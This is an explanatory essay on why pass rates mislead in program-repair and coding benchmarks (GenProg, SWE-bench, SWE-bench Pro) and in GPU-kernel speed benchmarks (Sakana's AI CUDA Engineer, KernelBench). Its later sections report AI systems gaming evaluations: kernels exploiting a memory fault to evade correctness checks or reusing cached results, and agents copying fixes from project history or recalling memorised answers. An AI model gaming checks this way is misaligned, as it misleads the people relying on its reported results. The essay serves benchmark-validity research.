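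The fitness score did little to guide GenProg's search. Most of the bugs had only one failing test, so *N* could only be 0 or 1. A patch that was nearly right scored no higher than the unpatched program, so breeding from the highest scorers did not bring the population closer to a repair. This would explain why, in RSRepair's experiments, random edits produced passing patches in fewer attempts than GenProg did.

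Other researchers found similar problems with repairs to Java programs. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), Durieux, Martinez and colleagues tried GenProg, Kali and a third system on 224 bugs. They examined 42 plausible patches by hand and judged only 8 undoubtedly correct. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports an attempt to get better patches for 224 bugs from the same collection by automatically generating extra tests. The extra tests often changed the patch a system produced, but were not effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones.

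### Why most passing patches are wrong

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, counted the patches available to two such systems, SPR and its successor Prophet, on the 69 real bugs in GenProg's collection. For 45 of the bugs, even the largest search spaces contained no correct patch, so any patch that passed the tests was wrong. Of the remaining 24 bugs, 15 had at most one correct patch in any search space, and none had more than four.

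Wrong patches that passed all the tests were far more common than correct ones. For the bugs outside php, SPR in its standard form found 2,558 passing patches in searches of up to 12 hours each, and only 8 were correct, or about 320 wrong patches for every correct one. For php, it found 197 passing patches, of which 15 were correct, or about 12 wrong for every correct one. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program had. These totals combine several bugs, and for three of the php bugs every passing patch was correct.

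Suppose that one correct patch and 300 wrong ones all pass the tests, and a system picks one of them at random. The chance that it picks the correct one is

1 / (1 + 300) ≈ 0.3 per cent

The tests in this example need not be careless. Let *r* be the share of correct patches among all the candidates and *q* the share of wrong candidates that pass, and assume that every correct patch passes. Then the probability that a passing patch is correct is

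*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*q*)

For bugs outside php, SPR's search space held about 46,000 patch templates on average. If a search has 50,000 candidates and only one is correct, tests that reject 99.4 per cent of the wrong ones still let 300 through, so only about 0.3 per cent of the passing patches are correct. For a randomly chosen passing patch to have even odds of being correct, the tests would have to reject all but one of the 49,999 wrong candidates.

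Now suppose that an experienced programmer who knows the code gets a patch right eight times out of ten, and that the tests catch only half of the wrong patches. Out of 100 patches, 80 correct ones and 10 wrong ones pass, so 89 per cent of the passing patches are correct, even though these tests reject a far smaller share of wrong patches than the tests in the previous example. The numbers are invented, but they show why passing tests can be a valid measure of a programmer's patches and an almost worthless measure of patches from a random search over the same program. Programmers also would not normally consider deleting a feature to stop it failing, so nobody writes a test to rule that out. Patches from language models, which benchmarks such as SWE-bench also judge by tests, probably fall somewhere in between.

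The calculation also suggests that a system could do better with the same tests if a larger share of the patches it tried first were correct. SPR uses hand-written rules to decide which kinds of change to try first. Prophet ranks candidates by how closely they resemble successful patches by human programmers. The first patch to pass was correct for 11 of the 69 bugs with SPR and for 15 with Prophet. Both systems used the same tests, so Prophet's advantage came from information that the tests did not contain.

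Enlarging the search space made Prophet's results worse. Long and Rinard let Prophet change more parts of each program and in more ways, which raised the number of bugs with a correct patch in the search space from 19 to 24. But the number of bugs for which the first patch to pass the tests was correct fell from 15 to 6. Of the other 18 bugs, 11 had a wrong patch that passed the tests first, and Prophet ran out of time on 7 before finding a passing patch.

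### Independent tests and novice programmers

Claire Le Goues, the lead author of the 2012 study, also helped run an experiment that used separate tests for building a patch and for judging it. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) collected 998 faulty versions of six short programs from an introductory programming course, including one that finds the median of three numbers and one that counts the syllables in a text. For each program, the instructor had written one set of tests from the specification. The researchers made a second set, mostly with software that generates inputs to exercise every branch of a model solution.

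GenProg received the instructor's tests, and the researchers held back the others. It found passing patches for 466 of 778 faulty programs, but the median patch passed only 75 per cent of the held-back tests. Each task had six to ten held-back tests, so a typical patch failed about two, and a single failure is enough to show that a program is wrong. Smith and colleagues call it overfitting when a patch passes the tests used to build it but fails others.

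GenProg's patches overfitted less when it was given more of the instructor's tests. The results were much worse when the researchers swapped the two test sets and used the generated tests to build the patches. Tests that exercise every branch of a model solution may miss mistakes in a student's program with different branches. When a program already passed most of its tests, GenProg and RSRepair were as likely to break something as to fix something.

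Smith and colleagues also compared the tools' repairs with the students' own. A grading system told the students how many of the instructor's tests their program passed but did not show them the tests. They could resubmit as often as they liked before the deadline, and their grade rose with the number passed. The researchers found that the students overfitted too, and that the tools did no worse than the students. In an earlier report on the experiment, with slightly different data, they found that GenProg's average patch was a little better than the students' and its median patch a little worse, a negligible difference overall.

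Tests can also mislead when the programmers are human. The students had a reason to raise the count and many chances to do so, and as beginners they understood their programs less well than a professional who maintains one for years. But matching beginners on programs of about 20 lines is weak evidence of an ability to repair software with millions of lines. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this limitation; they chose small programs because they needed many that came with two thorough sets of tests.

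Some of GenProg's developers helped with the criticism of their own results. Westley Weimer commented on a draft of the paper by Qi and colleagues, and Le Goues told them that libtiff's developers, not GenProg's, had written the scripts that checked only exit codes. In their introduction, Smith and colleagues write that GenProg "generated patches for" 55 of the 105 bugs, which is more careful than "Fixing" in the 2012 paper's subtitle. Their co-author Yuriy Brun begins his 2023 lecture, *Repairing Automated Repair*, with the cobra effect, named after a story in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

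Lehman and colleagues, who include Weimer and another of GenProg's developers, Stephanie Forrest, give a more favourable account. They call GenProg often successful, and report that in the cases of the empty list, the deleted files and the sleeping programs, a better fitness function or a ban on certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs. Qi and colleagues did not get this result when they strengthened the tests. The two accounts are compatible if GenProg was able to find correct repairs for those programs, as it might for a sorting routine, but not for most of the 105 bugs.

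Some repair systems, instead of evolving patches, work out from the tests what a piece of code must compute and then construct code that computes it. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) found in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* that these systems also overfit to the tests.

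## SWE-bench and the ability to write software

Researchers also usually use tests to judge patches written by language models. The best-known benchmark for this is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which scores a model by the percentage of real programming problems for which its patch passes the project's own tests. AI companies later used that percentage as a standard measure of how well their models write software.

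### How a task is built and scored

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store their projects and work on them together. Each project, or repository, has a public list of issues, which are bug reports and requests for features. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The maintainers then either merge it into the project or ask for changes.

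Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests with and without the human fix, and kept a task only if the fix made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

The model receives the text of the issue and the whole repository as it stood before the fix. On average, the repository has 438,000 lines of code, and the programmer who fixed the issue changed about 33 of them. The model never receives the tests. The scoring program applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group, which failed before the human fix, checks whether the patch resolves the issue, and the second, which already passed, checks whether the patch breaks anything else. The patch must pass every test in both groups.

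Hiding the tests removes one of GenProg's problems, because a model that has never seen the tests and submits only one patch can't keep trying patches until a wrong one passes.

The best model in the first trial, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 per cent of the tasks. Jimenez and colleagues called their benchmark a "faithful mirror of real world coding environments", but they also warned that passing tests does not guarantee reliable code. They had found that models' code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than code written by people.

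### What people took the percentage to mean

OpenAI made the first major revision on the assumption that scores were too low. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the tasks. In one, a user reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the function to give a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. Three developers examined each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault, which removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2 per cent on these, compared with 16 per cent on the original benchmark.

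The developers graded each task on whether the issue was clear and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. If the tests were too easy to pass, they could report this only in a free-text comment. The check was therefore much better at finding tasks that made scores too low than tasks that made them too high. OpenAI nevertheless wrote that if the tests for the issue pass, "this means the edit solves the issue". As part of its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for judging whether its models are becoming dangerous, it used the benchmark as one sign of how well a model can work without supervision.

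Buyers read the score more loosely. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) describes a fictional engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team so that the model can handle incoming bug reports. Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

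SWE-bench Verified tests a narrow part of writing software. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the developers expected an experienced engineer to need less than an hour for about 90 per cent of the tasks. Nearly half the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, and 87 per cent are bug fixes. Brand and Denain conclude that very high scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects. The benchmark contains almost no tasks that require designing a new system or working out what a vague request means.

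### What the maintainers would have merged

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined even this narrower claim by asking whether the people who run the projects would accept the patches that pass. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The three projects together account for 95 of the 500 tasks.

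The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and either accepted each one or asked for changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. Because the maintainers could not run the project's usual tests, METR told them that the patches had passed an automatic check. It also asked them not to mark a patch down for lacking new tests, which made the standard a little lower than usual. For the main results, METR assumed the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the automatic tests.

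Reviewers disagree about code, and some would reject a patch that others had approved. To measure this noise, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. A model as good as the original programmers would therefore score about 68 per cent in this review, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34 per cent of the tasks, the adjusted rate is

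34 / 68 = 50 per cent

Suppose the same model had passed the automatic tests on 74 per cent of the tasks. The two measures would then differ by 40 points without the adjustment and by 24 with it. The other 16 points come from the reviewers' strictness towards everyone.

The real results were similar to this example. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for the noise.

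The baseline is the least certain part of the calculation. With 47 patches, the standard error of the 68 per cent is about

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 47) ≈ 0.07

or 7 points, which METR's error margins leave out. If the true figure were 61 per cent, the model in the example would have an adjusted rate of 56 per cent, and if it were 75 per cent, the rate would be 45 per cent. The gap would still be 18 points in the first case and 29 in the second. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since their own projects had merged them, and this could have raised the baseline and made the models look worse by comparison.

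The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the reported problem, or had bugs of their own. Others fixed it but broke other code. Many had poor code quality, meaning they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A company that only needs a bug fixed may not care much about code quality, but whoever maintains the code later probably will. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were again roughly half their automatic ones.

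Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the tests do not measure.

METR also estimated that acceptance by maintainers was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. The standard error was 5.5, so the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These results provide little evidence about whether the gap is growing.

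METR was arguing against the assumption that a model with a score of 60 per cent could resolve 60 per cent of real issues without further help. Its study does not establish the limit of what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR used only one *scaffold*, the software that lets a model open files, run commands and edit code, and the newest model it tested dates from 2025. It thought that better instructions could probably fix many of the problems with code quality.

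### Wrong patches that pass

A maintainer can reject a patch that works, so METR's gap is larger than the number of wrong patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) looked only at whether patches were correct, using the passing patches of three coding agents (systems that combine a model with a scaffold) on SWE-bench Verified.

To save effort, the designers of SWE-bench had it run only the test files that the original programmer changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all of a project's tests, 7.8 per cent of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed. They also had a language model write new tests to find differences in behaviour between the agent's patch and the human patch, and it found a difference for 29.6 per cent of the passing patches. A difference is not always an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged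 28.6 per cent certainly wrong. The two checks together suggest that about 11 per cent of passing patches were wrong, and that counting them as correct had raised the agents' scores by about 6 points.

One of the wrong patches resembles GenProg's deletions. When a user of the mathematics library sympy switched off automatic evaluation, creating a point with real coordinates failed with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", because the check for imaginary numbers rejected all coordinates. The programmer who fixed the bug corrected the check. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which stopped the false error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. None of the benchmark's tests for that task included such a point.

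The share of wrong patches is far smaller than it was for GenProg, probably because a language model has learned from a lot of human-written code, so more of the patches it proposes are correct to begin with.

Many benchmarks for security repairs have a similar problem with a weaker test, which checks only whether the input that used to crash a program still crashes it. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes an experiment at Northwestern University with 112 real security bugs. The newest Claude model in the experiment stopped the crash for about 90 per cent of the bugs, but its repairs passed the maintainers' tests for the real fix in only about 61 per cent of cases.

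### Correct patches that fail

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. To find out whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

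They found serious faults in at least 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one issue was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to include type information in its diagrams. The hidden tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the human programmer had chosen and that did not appear in the issue. A working solution that named the function anything else failed before the tests checked any diagrams.

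In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue did not describe. One pull request in sympy had fixed three bugs. The task described only the third, but the tests covered all three, so a model that fixed only the bug described failed. The other 5.1 per cent had various faults.

Those 82 tasks are 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If they could be solved only by luck, the highest fair score would be 83.6 per cent, and the best models were within three points of it. The share of faulty tasks could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Few of those probably have tests that reject correct answers, but any tests that accept wrong ones would be hard to notice because they produce no failures to investigate.

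Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks were faulty. They reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best agents had solved and found 14 (35 per cent) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an estimate of about 6 per cent of the benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved raised it to 10 per cent.

The estimates differ mainly because OpenAI's reviewers found faults more often. If they had judged 35 per cent of their 138 tasks faulty, they would have counted 48 faulty tasks, or just under 10 per cent of the benchmark, which matches Brand and Denain's higher figure. Brand and Denain thought they were being strict, but fewer people read each task, and a reader who has already seen the human solution and finds its details natural can easily overlook an unfair test. Epoch AI, the research institute that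 published their estimate, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark.

By contrast, when METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automatic tests, from 27 tasks, they found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample was small and not random. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test would reject some correct solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge the particular patch that had failed, which could be bad for other reasons even if the test was unfair.

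### Training on the test problems

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as nearly impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the correct guess that Django might have added a setting of that name around version 4.1. Its training data evidently included information about later versions of Django.

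The projects and their fixes are public, and companies train models on large amounts of public code. When OpenAI launched SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, it warned that some of the problems were probably in models' training data. It later tested how far this had gone by having GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to elicit memorized details. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact change for one Django issue from a fragment of the issue's description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of an issue and its fix from only the task's identification number.

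This shows that all three models had seen at least some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI says that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but does not say how much more likely. GPT-5 also had the answers while it was writing the questions, so its questions could have revealed some of them. OpenAI had a second model check the clearest cases for this.

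Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of the same problem in 2023. They compared models' performance on tasks from before 2023 and from 2023 onward, and were reassured to find little difference for most models. But the best of those models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the tasks even when shown which files to edit, so there were few successes that memory could have explained.

Unfair tests also give an advantage to models that remember the fix. A capable model that has never seen pylint's fix will probably fail, because it has no reason to call its function `get_annotation`, while a weaker model that remembers the fix can pass. On such a task, the score mostly measures whether the model has seen the answer.

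### The replacement and its retraction

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended that other companies use SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released five months before. Scale AI's paper *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes the benchmark as harder and more varied, with code that models had not yet seen. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Scale AI took the 731 public tasks from projects chosen because their licences make companies wary of training on the code. Human experts rewrote unclear issues instead of discarding them. The average solution changes 107 lines in four files, according to Scale AI's research site, Scale Labs.

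The design was meant to correct the known faults, and OpenAI found fewer signs of memorised answers than in SWE-bench Verified. No model could reproduce a whole solution word for word. The best score on the public tasks then rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave a count of 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the 731). In the other, five human engineers reviewed each task, and the count was 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

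Many faults were familiar, such as tests that required unstated details and issues that left out what the tests would check. Some issues pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. But this audit also counted tests too weak to reject an incomplete fix. The human engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1 per cent.

These counts suggest that the highest scores included passes on unfair tasks. Of the 200 tasks in the agents' lower count, about 30 were faulty mainly because of a weak test. The other 170 had tests or instructions that were unfair to a correct solution, which leaves 561 tasks in the rest of the benchmark. A score of 80.3 per cent means about 587 passes, so even a model that passed all 561 must also have passed at least 26 of the unfair tasks. It may have guessed the missing requirements or known the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI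 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change history.

SWE-bench Pro remained in use after the retraction. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, list nine coding benchmarks from the reports published with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. SWE-bench Verified is not among them, but the report on Claude Opus 5.5 still includes SWE-bench Pro. Of the eight benchmarks they could analyse, seven use the share of tasks passed as a measure, and only two come with an explicit statement of the ability they are supposed to measure.

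FrontierCode, one of the newer benchmarks, comes closer to METR's question. Maintainers write the tasks and set the criteria, and a language model helps to judge whether a patch follows the project's conventions and stays within the scope of the request. Berndt and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown how well such judgements reflect code quality. Ganhotra wants anyone who publishes a coding score to release their audit results with it. He notes that OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks but did not say which tasks it had found to be broken.

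### One score with two errors

A score on SWE-bench can be too high because weak tests accept wrong patches, and too low because unfair tests reject correct ones. Both can happen in the same run. The table shows an invented model that passes 400 of 500 tasks. It assumes that 11 per cent of the passing patches are wrong, as Wang and colleagues estimated for their agents, and that unfair tests rejected 30 correct patches.

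| | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 356 | 44 | 400 |
| Failed the tests | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 386 | 114 | 500 |

The model scores 80 per cent and has really written correct patches for 77.2 per cent of the tasks. The score looks accurate to within three points, although the tests misjudged 74 patches. If *a* is the number of wrong patches that pass, *r* the number of correct ones that fail and *N* the number of tasks, the error in the score is

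(*a* − *r*) / *N*

so the two kinds of mistake partly cancel. Repairing only one of them can therefore make the score worse. If an auditor fixed the unfair tests and left the weak ones alone, the 30 correct patches would pass and the score would rise to 86 per cent. The error would grow from 2.8 to 8.8 points, even though every test that the auditor had changed was now better. An audit that starts from the tasks models fail, like the one in February 2026, has this bias built in.

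The size of the error also depends on the intended outcome. If the experimenter wants patches that maintainers would merge, and about half of the passing patches fall short of that, as in METR's study, then the same 80 per cent score corresponds to a merge rate nearer 40 per cent. The Northwestern experiment on security bugs had errors in both directions too. Some agents looked up the real fix online or in the project's history. Another agent wrote a correct fix, but the benchmark counted it as a failure because a test the agent had added clashed with the maintainers' test file.

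### Whether the scores still rank models

People who use these benchmarks can reply that they never took the percentage literally. They need to know which model is better, and a score that is wrong by the same amount for every model still ranks the models correctly. METR partly agreed, saying its results were no reason to stop comparing models by benchmark.

The defence holds for large differences between models. Claude 2 resolved about 2 per cent of the original tasks, and nobody who has examined the benchmark's faults believes they explain the gap between Claude 2 and the models that score 80 per cent on successor benchmarks. The ranking is much less reliable at the top of the table, where buyers and companies look most closely.

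Stronger tests change how agents rank on SWE-bench. *UTBoost* (2025) describes extra tests and a corrected program for reading the results, which together exposed 169 patches that had wrongly passed SWE-bench Verified. Eleven of the 45 ranks changed, though often by little. The top agent's score fell from 55 to 53.6 per cent, level with the agent that had been second. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a more thorough attempt, with harder tests for 251 of the 500 tasks. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order, and four of the top five agents changed places significantly.

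The results also contain too little information to separate the leaders. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the top agents on SWE-bench Verified all solve the same 285 tasks and fail the same 51, so at most 164 tasks can distinguish any of them. Two agents with close scores usually differ on far fewer. Suppose they differ on 40, and the first solves 23 of these and the second 17, which gives the first a lead of six tasks, or 1.2 points. If the agents were equally good, each of the 40 would be like a coin toss, and the lead would typically vary by about √40 ≈ 6 tasks by chance alone. The paper found that the leaderboard can separate agents into only two or three broad tiers.

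A model's rank also depends partly on its scaffold. GPT-4o scored 23 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with one scaffold and 33.2 per cent with another. For some models, changing the scaffold changed the score by almost 30 points, more than the range of the top thirty entries, and the scaffold that suited one model best did not always suit another. A company that buys the leading model and uses it with a different scaffold may do no better than it would with a lower-ranked model.

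Even a correct ranking of models by tests may not match their ranking by usefulness. METR noted that GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. When METR used its data to estimate how long a task each model could complete half of the time, GPT-5 came second of the five by the automatic tests but tied for last by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are rough, and five models are too few to settle the matter. But the order changed because maintainers care about how code is written, while the tests only run it, and more or better tests of the same kind would not change that.

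## GPU programs judged by measured speed

SWE-bench's tests check whether a program works, not how fast it runs. To reward speed, an experimenter must also time the program and compare it with a slower one. The score then depends on the correctness check, the timing and the choice of the slower program, and a fault in any of them can give a poor program an excellent score.

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs thousands of calculations at once. A *GPU kernel* is a small program that runs on it, usually to carry out one step of a neural network, such as multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). Most researchers describe their networks in PyTorch, a Python library that calls kernels written by specialists. But a new idea may have no suitable kernel. *KernelBench*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, gives the example of a researcher whose new design could make language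 models 30 per cent more efficient, but whose PyTorch prototype runs five times slower than the standard design. Someone then has to write a kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, and few people can do that well.

The lab's benchmark, also called KernelBench, has 250 tasks. Each is a piece of PyTorch code, and the aim is to write a kernel that produces the same output in less time. The measure is the speedup:

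speedup = PyTorch's time / the kernel's time

A speedup of 2 means the kernel takes half as long. The speedup counts only if the kernel's output matches PyTorch's within a small tolerance.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced a system that wrote such kernels automatically. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes its four stages. In the first two, a language model rewrites the PyTorch code in a simpler form and then translates it into a CUDA kernel. If the kernel fails to run or gives the wrong output, the model tries again with a summary of the error. The third stage uses evolutionary search to develop faster kernels from the first working one. In the fourth, an archive of earlier kernels supplies examples for new tasks.

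In the breeding stage, language models do the job that random mutation did in GenProg. The software shows them up to five kernels that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asks for new ones. It runs and times four proposals per round, and the correct ones can be used as examples in the next round.

Sakana wanted correct and fast code, but the software could only select kernels that passed its check and had a short measured time. A kernel that passed the check without doing the work would also be very fast, so the software would show it to the models as the best example.

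Sakana said that its kernels often ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, but the median speedup in the paper was 1.34 over all 250 tasks. On 186 of those tasks, the best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch's, with a median speedup of 1.52. Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels that it called verified.

Outsiders soon tested some of the kernels. One that was claimed to be about 150 times faster than PyTorch ran about 3 times slower. The results also changed depending on whether the evaluation ran the kernel or PyTorch first. The order should not have mattered, because a kernel that computes its own answer gives the same answer either way.

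The evaluation code had a memory-handling fault that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes Sakana's statement in an update four days after the paper's date. In it, Sakana acknowledged the fault and said the system could also exploit faults in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, said it had made the evaluation more robust and promised a revised paper. In the copy of the statement on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanked the readers who had tested the kernels, naming one of them.

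Before publication, Sakana caught the system reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run and discarded some early results. As with Krčah's jumpers, finding one exploit did not rule out others. The 150-fold speedup was another reason to check again, because the median successful kernel in Sakana's results was only about 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

### Correct kernels with misleading speedups

The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025), reports an average speedup of 3.13 for a newer version of the system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks. When the team excluded tasks they considered compromised, the average fell to 1.49.

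They excluded nearly 90 tasks, so if both figures are simple averages, the excluded tasks had an average speedup of about 5. A few extreme results can account for much of that. One kernel's speedup of 123.6 by itself adds about 0.6 to an average over 200 tasks. It would barely change the median, which is one reason the median speedups in the original paper were smaller than the headline figure.

That kernel's output was correct. One of the task's later steps was a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The previous steps had reduced each list to a single number, so the softmax always produced 1. The remaining steps applied a fixed formula to that 1, so the answer was the same whatever the data. The kernel skipped the softmax and put 1 into the formula. Its code still contained the long calculation that should have come first, but nothing used the result, so the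 compiler that translates the code for the GPU could omit it.

Another kernel, with a speedup of 51, did perform its task, which was to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, one with zeros everywhere except along one diagonal. This only requires multiplying each row of the other matrix by a single number, but the PyTorch code carried out the full multiplication, zeros included. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full method takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, while the short method takes 17 million multiplications. The short method was legitimate, but a programmer could get much the same gain by rewriting one line of PyTorch, so the speedup reflects waste in the original code more than skill at programming GPUs.

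The lower average may leave out some fair tasks, because most of the excluded tasks were removed only because a language model judged their PyTorch code inefficient. Some of the speedups on those tasks may also have been useful to someone whose own code had the same inefficiency.

Lange and colleagues also built a benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several kinds of input. Their best speedups on it were about 2.5x. They optimised each kernel for one input size, then timed it on others. Kernels for some simple operations lost much of their advantage at the new sizes, while a kernel for a block of an image-recognition network kept it. A real speedup at one size may therefore not apply to the sizes a user needs.

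### Limits set by the hardware

A speedup can be impossible, and an experimenter can often discover this without reading the kernel. The H100, the GPU on which Sakana ran its tests, can carry about 3.35 terabytes a second to or from its main memory. A kernel that has to move 1 gigabyte therefore needs at least

1 GB / 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.0003 seconds

or 0.3 milliseconds. If the clock shows less, either the measurement is faulty or the kernel did not move all the data.

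The GPU can also perform only so many arithmetic operations a second. If a task needs *F* operations and must move *D* bytes, and the chip can manage at most *P* operations and *W* bytes a second, the shortest possible time is

*T*(min) = max(*F*/*P*, *D*/*W*)

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which describes a repaired version of the benchmark, gives the shortest time in which an H100 could multiply two full matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, which need 0.138 milliseconds at the H100's peak rate of 990 trillion a second for the number format used. Moving the data takes only 0.029 milliseconds, so the arithmetic sets the limit, and any measured time below 0.138 milliseconds is an error.

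The same limit caps the speedup at PyTorch's time divided by *T*(min). If PyTorch takes 1.5 milliseconds on a task that moves 1 gigabyte, no kernel can be more than about 5 times faster. A speedup of 150 would mean finishing in 0.01 milliseconds, but the memory can move only 33.5 megabytes in that time.

A result can pass this check and still be wrong. A kernel that computes the wrong thing slowly will pass, and so will a faulty measurement that reports a 1.2x speedup as 2x when the largest possible speedup is 5x. The Stanford lab points out that even well-optimised kernels usually take longer than the minimum possible time, so a time very close to that minimum also deserves a second look.

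The limit must be based on the work the task requires, which may be less than PyTorch does. With a diagonal matrix, the short method only has to read one full matrix and write another. In the number format of the Stanford example, that means moving 67 megabytes, which takes 0.02 milliseconds. An experimenter who counted all 137 billion operations would set the limit at 0.138 milliseconds and wrongly reject a valid kernel. The memory limit also assumes that the data comes from main memory, but a small amount may still be in the chip's faster cache from an earlier run.

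### Repairs to KernelBench

Some of the benchmark's faults made good kernels look worse than they were. Dozens of the original tasks ran in millionths of a second, and at that scale most of the measured time can be the fixed cost of starting a kernel. If *c* is that cost, and PyTorch and the new kernel take *a* and *b* to do the actual work, the measured speedup is

(*c* + *a*) / (*c* + *b*)

If startup takes *c* = 10 microseconds and the work itself takes *a* = 4 microseconds in the old kernel and *b* = 2 in the new one, the measured speedup is only 14/12, or about 1.17, even though the new kernel does the work twice as fast. The Stanford lab enlarged the tasks so that most would take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One simple operation went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds, long enough to make the startup time negligible.

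The lab also repaired tasks whose answers hardly depended on the input. METR had filtered out 43 of the original tasks for such faults, including outputs so close to zero that a kernel could return almost anything and stay within the tolerance. The lab preferred to fix tasks where it could, for example by moving misplaced softmax operations so that the outputs varied again. It kept some operations that METR had flagged, because real networks use them. It also added an option to draw test inputs from several random distributions instead of one, which makes it harder for a kernel to pass with code that only works on typical numbers.

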